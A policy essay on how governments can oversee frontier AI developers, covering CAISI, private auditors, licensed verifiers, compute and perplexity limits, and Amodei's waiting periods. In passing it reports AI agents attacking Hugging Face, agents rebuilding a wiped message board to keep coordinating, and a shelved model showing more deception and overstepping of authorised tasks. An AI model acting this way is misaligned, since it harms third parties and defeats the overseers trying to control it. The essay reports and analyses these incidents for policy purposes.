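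A government that avoids hiring industry experts is still exposed to industry influence. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in Washington, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. Some of this lobbying concerned other subjects, but Meta alone spent more than twice what Congress gave CAISI. Transformer reports that when lawmakers' staff don't understand a technical point, they often rely on company-sponsored briefings. Some fellowships that place technologists in Congress also have industry links. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, broadly likes these fellowships but asks why Congress relies on privately funded expertise when it "can just hire it itself".

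Congress once had its own neutral experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports from 1972 onwards. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, oversaw it. Congress closed the office in the 1990s to shrink the government, when it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Supervision by both parties is evidently not enough to protect neutral experts.

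### CAISI's year

CAISI's staff are widely thought to include some of the best technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend. Yet 2026 was not a good year for the centre, which suggests that expertise is not all that matters.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, to lead it. The White House had him removed after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. If that account is right, an official's ties to a company can make him a political target, in addition to the more common worry that he will favour his former employer.

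In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. The ban on publishing its assessments followed in June. In July Chris Fall, Burns's successor, resigned after three months, and the government gave no reason. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of security flaws, and left CAISI off the list of participants, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted. The head of CAISI's parent institute has run the centre since.

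With a budget of $100 million, CAISI could have tested more models more thoroughly, but the White House could still have dismissed its director and kept its findings secret. Developers and other agencies would have had no more obligation to listen to it. The House bill would at least write the centre's job into law, making the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish.

The same bill calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave its parent institute. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, since the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome a warning about a profitable product. The Department of Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A draft of a larger bill would have CAISI license private auditors.

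In October the White House was planning to transfer three senior CAISI officials to its own staff, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. They would answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. By November, former officials were saying that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally.

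Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, also worries that treating model safety as a national security matter will keep decisions secret and push consumer protection and civil rights aside. These fears are reasonable given the administration's record in April and June.

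Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre influence and money, and this view has some merit. CAISI might have had more say in June if its leaders had been closer to the president. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to where decisions are made. Kratsios had also publicly supported more resources for CAISI before the planned move.

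Britain offers some support for this view. Leung advises the prime minister on AI while serving as UK AISI's chief technology officer, and according to Transformer, the institute's staff have more influence across government than CAISI's. But political upheaval has affected the institute too. It has an interim director, and in July a new government broke up the department it belonged to. It can also be slow to respond to elected politicians. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that the institute left its request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months.

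But UK AISI still publishes research, including results that embarrass developers and, since its testing accident in July, results that embarrass the institute. Outsiders can therefore compare at least some of its findings with what ministers do. As long as CAISI publishes nothing, nobody outside the government can tell whether its staff persuaded the president or had their report changed by his aides. Congress could require the centre to publish a version of each assessment without the dangerous details, and could protect its director from dismissal without cause as far as the constitution allows. CAISI's experts could then work closely with the president with less risk to their independence.

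## Relying on private auditors and company staff

A government that can't hire enough specialists can rely on specialists employed elsewhere to check AI developers. Officials then need to know less about AI models, but they still need to know something about the people doing the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors examine developers from the outside. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would have the government license private bodies to certify developers, and would protect certified developers from some lawsuits. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that grew out of the draft Great American AI Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. The EU has appointed a Scientific Panel to advise its AI Office.

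| | Who picks the checker | Who pays | What the checker can see | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits, as Brundage and colleagues describe them | The developer, for now | The developer, for now | Anything from a restricted connection to everything, depending on the level | The developer can usually fix the problem before the auditor publishes |
| Ball's certifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | Presumably the developer | Each certifier sets its own terms | The certifier can withdraw the legal protection |
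| FRONTIER Act verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | Presumably the developer | All the unredacted material they reasonably need | The Commerce Department gets the report, and the developer has to answer it |
| EU Scientific Panel | The European Commission | The public | Whatever is public or the Commission passes on | The AI Office decides whether to investigate |

### What an audit can establish

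An auditor who spends three weeks examining a model can't vouch for the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit to state which of four "assurance levels" it provides, so that readers know how much to rely on it.

| Level | Length and cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
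| 2 (moderate) | Several months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work and cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs and skilled fraud |
| 3 (high) | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system itself |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Even fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

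At level 1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company tells it. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits of this kind. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 nobody knew how to audit at levels 3 and 4, the two highest, though Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 with quick investment. The leading developers could easily afford an audit at any of the four levels.

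An accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about the company. Developers have many models at once, and the one they show an auditor may be the best behaved. An unreleased OpenAI prototype led the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so an audit of the products OpenAI was selling would have missed it. A developer may also loosen a filter or give a model a new tool the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that a certificate lapse automatically when the facts behind it change. Germer (2026) draws on accounting in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* to argue that oversight starts too late unless companies keep records as events happen.

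Auditors can't make a company act on their findings, so an audit is much more useful when a regulator can act on it than when only the company's leaders see it. In the proposal, the company's board and executives get the full report, as do regulators in some cases, and the public gets a summary. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to lead work on responsible AI at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

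Many people in this debate have a stake in it. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, campaigns for compulsory audits of all frontier developers, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Several people who co-wrote the proposal work for groups that test models and might be hired to do some of the audits. They are also among the few people who have done this work, so it would be hard to write a good proposal without them.

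### Certificates and protection from lawsuits

Ball's plan is voluntary for developers. A government commission licenses several private bodies, each of which writes its own safety standards. A developer that joins picks one of these bodies, meets its standards and submits to an annual audit. In return, nobody can sue the developer for harm that a user causes by misusing its model. The protection doesn't cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as an attack by a model that escapes during testing.

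Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. The victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and sells the water. If the seller had to pay for everything anyone did with that intelligence, nobody would sell the water for long. The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks, because a developer can to some extent train a model to refuse to help a fraudster, which a phone company can't do with its phones.

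If developers can choose their certifier, they may all choose the most lenient one. Ball proposes that when the government revokes a certifier's licence, every developer it certified should lose its protection. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid a certifier that also certifies careless developers. But officials may hesitate to revoke a licence. If three of the six largest developers shared a certifier, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. Ball accepts that the penalty is blunt and expects officials to save it for serious misconduct, so ordinary sloppiness might go unpunished.

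Ball's plan would also make much more depend on the certifier. Today, a victim can still try to sue if an overseer misses a fault, but under the plan a victim of misuse usually couldn't. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit this protection from lawsuits, for example to incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage, or could merely presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise.

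Congress is considering a quite different approach. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would have licensed the verifiers, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. People could still have brought product liability claims against developers, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, then split the draft into 11 bills. They put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, under which a new Commerce Department official would license the verifiers. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

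The bill would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety plans. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their plans are good enough. This covers models that only the company's staff use.

A verifier would have to report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold a bad report or negotiate over it before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to say what it was doing about the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was adequate. If the verifier saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

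The bill is less clear about ordinary faults. It fines developers up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to answer a report, but sets no clear penalty for answering a report without fixing the faults. The Commerce Department could write rules on when developers must fix a fault. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his plan, has championed licensed verifiers and supports the bill. Fathom (2026) wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

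Verifiers would lose their licence if a model they had passed turned out to be too dangerous, unless they had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This gives them a good reason to report faults in writing. But the bill also protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless somebody can show by clear and convincing evidence that their wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. Few firms might take the work without that protection, but it also means that a careless verifier risks little more than its licence.

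The bill also requires verifiers to judge whether protection is adequate, which it defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is very hard to judge, because two honest experts could agree on every test result and still weigh cheaper medical research against a small chance of mass death differently. An elected government would be handing a private firm a decision that is only partly technical.

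### Scientists who advise the regulator

The EU's panel doesn't have a client to please, because the Commission appoints its 60 members and the AI Act requires them to be independent of developers. They help design tests and advise on which models carry systemic risk. Under Article 90 of the Act, they can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Office can then demand information or test the model, but it doesn't have to.

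The panel's members have other jobs and no right to enter a developer's offices. To get information from a company, they have to persuade the Commission to ask for it. A panel like this can warn that a published testing method is worthless, or tell officials whether a developer's answer makes sense. It would have had little chance of noticing the early signs of the Hugging Face attack, which were visible only inside OpenAI.

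Expert advisers help a regulator most when it already gathers information well. Its officials also have to know enough to ask the advisers useful questions.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let aircraft makers' employees do part of its certification work for decades. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees belonged to the unit that did this work, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them. Boeing paid these employees, but they were supposed to act for the FAA when they approved something. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

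In both crashes, a single sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had known for years that this could be dangerous. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) found that four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

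In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The program could now move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and operate at low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change. Key certification engineers said they didn't, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. The FAA had also agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

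Some people at the FAA had the information, but the people who needed it didn't. An aviation engineer with ordinary expertise can see why a powerful system that relies on one sensor is worrying, as long as someone tells them about it.

In a 2019 review commissioned by the FAA, aviation authorities from several countries concluded that the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. They also thought that the FAA engineers who oversaw Boeing might have had limited experience with key parts of the aircraft. But they wrote that a regulator can delegate a great deal without compromising safety if it stays sufficiently involved.

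In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they perceived potential undue pressure. The House committee also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

After the first crash, the FAA had much better information. It told pilots how to respond to the fault, and in December 2018 it estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate. Like Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, FAA officials understood the warning but gave the company too much time.

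The White House accord relies on frontier developers' own staff, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's. Boeing's employees kept quiet even though they had a formal duty to the FAA, and a safety team that answers only to its employer has even less reason to alert the government.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it and to give them advisers at the agency whom they can talk to directly. It also requires manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. But in January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because four bolts were missing, even though the FAA itself had issued that aircraft's certificate.

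### A scheme that made auditors more honest

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors reported only 7% of factories above the legal limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually were.

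Working with the state regulator, the economists changed the rules for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, who got a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors under these rules were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

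Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so they clearly already knew how to measure pollution. The critics' main claim, that auditors try to please whoever pays them, is right at least for Gujarat, but a government can largely fix this problem by changing who chooses and pays the auditors.

The result may not fully apply to AI, because judging a developer's safety plan is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. A second team can check a smoke reading by repeating it in an afternoon, but teams judging whether a risk is "acceptable" can't be expected to agree.

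### Speed, money and the government's own experts

Supporters of private verification argue mainly that it can move faster. Trahan's office calls private organisations "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator. These organisations can pay market salaries, and competing verifiers can adopt better tests without waiting for a new regulation. Ball also expects them to invent new methods, such as using AI systems to monitor developers automatically. The supporters have a strong case, given how slowly the EU AI Office has hired.

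But private auditors would recruit from the same small group of people as governments and developers. Many of these people own shares in a developer, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members own some if they disclose it. They also warn that an auditor may go easy on a client to keep its business, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. They want progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

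A shortage of verifiers could also unintentionally slow development. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* gives a hypothetical example in which only three firms qualify to inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The essay also cites a report that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models because he thinks outside audits aren't enough. But OpenAI backs compulsory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Large companies can afford these audits more easily than small ones, and Bogen's organisation warns of both "regulatory moats" and capture.

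A simple calculation shows how much checking a government would still have to do. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients, all worth the same to it. If it reports a serious fault honestly, it loses that client and keeps *n* − 1. If it hides the fault, it keeps all of them unless the government finds out and revokes its licence. When the chance of discovery is *p*, hiding the fault leaves the auditor with (1 − *p*) × *n* clients on average. Honesty is then the better business decision only if

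*p* > 1/*n*.

To keep an auditor honest, the chance of discovery needs to be one in ten if the auditor has ten clients, and one in two if it has two. This is a problem for frontier AI, because there are so few developers that a specialised auditor will probably have only a handful of clients. The calculation ignores the auditor's conscience and reputation, and assumes that a client always leaves after a bad report. If the government assigned auditors, as in Gujarat, the client couldn't leave, and a much smaller chance of discovery would be enough.

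Suppose that six developers each get a report every six months and that auditors have four clients each. The government would have to recheck a quarter of the 12 reports, or three a year. If each recheck cost as much as a level 2 audit, the three would cost at least $3 million, or a fifth of the roughly $15 million that CAISI has available this year. This optimistically assumes that a recheck always finds what the auditor hid.

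Officials could pay outsiders to do the rechecking too, but eventually two teams of experts will disagree about the same model, and an official will have to decide which one to believe. Licensing verifiers requires similar knowledge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could license a verifier only after finding every element of its plan adequate, including its test methods. The bill provides for expert panels to help with this, but an official who has never run an evaluation would still struggle to judge whether a well-written plan is sound.

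A government that relies on private auditors therefore still needs a small group who test models themselves, partly because specialists who only read other people's reports soon fall behind. A group the size of UK AISI could probably do this for all the frontier developers, and CAISI's staff of about 30 might manage it if they did little else. The testers would also need the legal right to see what the auditors saw. Without it, they could repeat only the tests that a developer let them run.

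American developers have agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but these auditors will start work under much weaker rules. Without a common method of testing, one auditor may pass a model that another would fail, and officials may have no way to notice.

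## What it takes to order and enforce a slowdown

Any official can tell a developer to slow down, but even a willing developer wouldn't know how to comply. It could train a smaller model next time, keep its strongest model away from the staff building the next one, or finish everything on schedule and sell it three months later. These choices would have very different effects on safety. Somebody has to decide what the developer must slow, how to measure it, which companies the order covers and what will end the delay.

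The people who build the models haven't settled these questions either. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later, when the number of signatories had passed 1,200, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI backed the idea in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. If so many insiders think these tools still need building, officials' lack of technical expertise can't be the only obstacle.

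The companies want the government involved because none of them can slow the others. Each might prefer that everyone slowed down, but a company that slows alone loses its place while its rivals carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem in its title. Dario Amodei proposed in September that companies in democracies agree on common limits. He called this legally challenging because competitors would need an antitrust waiver even to discuss it, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The developers lack authority over the whole industry, which a government can have without knowing more about AI than they do.

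### Limiting computing power

A compute limit is the easiest limit to check, because training a frontier model takes a building full of specialised chips. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments use compute as a stand-in for danger because developers know roughly how much compute a training run will need before they start it, but often learn what the model can do only afterwards.

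An inspector who knows how many chips a company has, and how long they ran, can use simple arithmetic to work out the largest run the company could have completed. For example, if a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29 days on 100,000 chips or 290 days on 10,000.

Developers also use the same chips to answer customers' questions, so the inspector still has to find out how much of that capacity went into training. Belfield would have developers notify the government before each large run and have data centres send auditors anonymised reports on chip use. An auditor could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. Engineers would have to build this system, but officials could use it without being able to train a model.

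Officials could enforce the limit by barring companies that break it from buying large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield points out that one to three companies control many steps in making these chips, whereas most sensitive nuclear goods have more manufacturers. Very large training runs would also be hard to hide. He thought that by 2030 a developer might train a model with 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, using about as much electricity as a city of a million people.

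Unfortunately, a compute limit gets weaker as developers learn to do more with less. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed limit of *C* operations will, after *t* years, allow a model that would once have taken

*C* × *g*^*t*.

If *g* were 3, an invented figure, a model trained at the limit after two years would be as capable as one that used nine times as much compute at the start. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original level. Measuring *g* is an urgent research problem, and the developers have most of the data. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

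### Limiting a model's score

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage and record the probability *p* it assigned to each actual next token. The average of −log *p* over all tokens is the log-perplexity, so a lower score means better predictions.

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. Pachocki says that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a score of about 0.76, or 47%. He expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70,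 or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

Pachocki wants developers to stay below agreed limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone", as quoted in Mint's *Explained*. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitoring systems, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

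Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit would account for more efficient training. Developers can also track the score during a run and stop before they exceed the limit. But perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage of training. Thezvi notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, scored about the same. OpenAI had made most of its progress in later stages of training and in models that reason at length. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress.

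Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Each company splits text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and method of splitting text to make its score comparable, and reported 0.819 for its own model. A regulator with a few engineers could compare every company's models this way, using a secret set of test data. An official could then tell from the score whether a model had crossed a threshold. Deciding whether to set that threshold at 0.75 or 0.70 would be much harder, and even OpenAI's chief scientist can't say how models' abilities would differ between those scores.

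### Limiting the work AI does on AI

Amodei's main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which then build even better ones. He observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. On 30 November 2026, he proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one, so that people could study the new model first. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compared the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

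Anthropic has started with its own 14-day wait, which may get longer (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Safety research is exempt.

To see how the wait would work, suppose the first new generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before because AI does more of the work. Suppose also that nobody works on the next generation during a wait.

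| Generations built | No wait | 14-day waits | 60-day waits | 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 months | 22 months | 25 months | 27 months |
| 5 | 23 months | 25 months | 31 months | 35 months |
| 10 | 24 months | 28 months | 42 months | 51 months |

The wait slows development only a little while models take many months to build, but a great deal once they take weeks. A 90-day wait limits developers to about four generations of models a year, however fast AI gets at research, and a 14-day wait limits them to 26. The real delay would be shorter than the table shows, because staff and older models would keep working during the wait.

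Amodei's rule is attractive for a weak regulator because the number of days is fixed and officials don't have to predict what the next model will do. They could partly check compliance from records of who used which model and when. But the rule applies only to a new model that advances the frontier, so a developer could make a series of small improvements and argue that none of them counts. Somebody would also have to decide what it means to help build a successor, which isn't obvious when a programmer asks the new model to fix a bug in software that the company uses both to serve customers and to train models.

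The safety exemption is harder still, because only people who have trained models could reliably tell safety experiments from work that will improve the next model. Officials could avoid this judgement by banning all internal use for 90 days, and they could check compliance from the same records, but this would also stop the safety work that the delay is meant to allow.

### Stops by people who had the facts

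In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Exame, citing The Wall Street Journal, says the model had done worse in safety tests. According to a Reuters report that month, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

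An instruction to stop can be as precise as any other if the people who give it know enough. Here some of the best-informed people in the world chose to stop, which counts against the argument from ignorance, which treats "stop" as what people say when they know nothing more useful. They knew which model to hold back, which tests it had done badly on and what a replacement would have to do better. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, by contrast, stopped two models without explaining what would make them acceptable.

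OpenAI paused model training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Axios. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). It has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

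A release pause is the easiest kind for outsiders to see, since anyone can check whether a product is on sale. But the company can still use the model internally. In all these cases, the company set its own standard and judged its own results. The pauses also did not bind other companies, and Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn.

### A power to block

Amodei's plan would give the government some of the authority that OpenAI used on itself. Developers would have to assess the risks before training or deploying a powerful model, and the government could block a model that failed independent tests. Developers also couldn't train or deploy more capable models until they met matching safety standards. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were already working in September on a power to block unsafe models and a legal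 duty of care for AI companies. Their draft would also override state AI laws, whereas Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas.

The plan says little about who would judge the evidence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi broadly supports the plan but doesn't see how to write requirements for risk reports that a reluctant company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its own use.

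The power to block a model also depends on how many staff the government has. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the framework would ensure evaluation before release only if CAISI had the capacity to finish on time.

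Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each submit four models a year and that each evaluation takes ten people eight weeks. The 20 evaluations would take 1,600 person-weeks. A staff of 30, each working 46 weeks a year, could supply 1,380, enough for 17 evaluations. Under the proposed framework, the other three models would go on sale without a finished evaluation. If the law instead blocked every model until its evaluation was finished, those three would wait and the queue would grow each year. The government would then slow AI down unintentionally, at a rate that depended on how many testers it recruited and not on how dangerous the models were.

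*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ability to build AI systems, the ability to check them and the authority to stop them now belong to different parties, with nothing connecting the three. It calls for each developer to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. These figures would help officials choose a waiting period. For example, a 90-day wait is too short if a proper check takes 120 days.

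They also want somebody to test every power to stop before it is needed in an emergency. OpenAI's experience in the summer shows why. When the company wiped the message board its agents were using, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. An official who had ordered OpenAI to shut the board down would have seen the company comply and might have considered the matter resolved.

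### The case for a full halt

Some people would avoid most of these judgements by stopping development altogether. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Officials don't need much expertise to conclude that nobody should build such a system if its developers don't know how to make it safe.

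A halt takes less technical judgement than Amodei's plan because nobody has to decide which models are safe enough, which experiments count as safety research or how fast is too fast. But officials still have to define what developers may not build. Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", and nobody can measure that before a model exists. In practice the law would need to use something measurable instead, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size.

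Officials could at first enforce such a ban by counting chips. As researchers found ways to train equally powerful models with less compute, officials would have to lower the limit, and they would need people who could judge by how much. A permanent ban therefore needs more technical knowledge the longer it lasts.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and he thinks safe development is possible. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development wasn't possible. Thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out in time that it couldn't. Thezvi also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that every country joined.

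### Capture, resilience and China

Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Axios reported in December that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays a similar complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that the big developers would write the rules and use them to keep others out. He also thinks the regulator is the plan's weak point, because Amodei writes at length about how to align AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off.

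This objection has some merit. Officials who can't design a test will be tempted to accept one from the best-informed company, and that company will probably find its own test easy to pass. But the waiting period would apply only to models that advance the frontier, so it would hold back leaders such as Anthropic and give their rivals time to catch up. That makes it a poor way to protect a monopoly. A stronger reason for suspicion is that companies sometimes lobby against the rules they praise. Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory audits in several states.

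In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They want governments to focus on reforming institutions and making society more resilient rather than on a slowdown. Officials are better placed to do much of this work. For example, making sure a hospital can restore its computers after an attack takes knowledge of hospitals and computer security, and this preparation helps whichever model the attacker used.

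Resilience takes time, though, and some developers doubt that there is enough. According to Infobae, Amodei estimated in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a guess by somebody arguing for a slowdown, but if it is even roughly right, hospitals and power companies can't repair their systems fast enough at the present pace. OpenAI's Sam Altman said one reason to pace AI development is to give society time "to harden". A slowdown is more useful if people spend it repairing systems such as hospital computers.

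Foreign competition is a more serious objection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei himself says that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is six months, a 90-day delay that China didn't match would use up about half of it.

Amodei proposes slowing China as well, through stricter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection against theft of models. He thinks these measures would give the United States enough of a lead to adopt careful rules at home. Export controls may widen the lead, but their effect depends on enforcement, and no one can be sure how much of the lead a given delay would erase.

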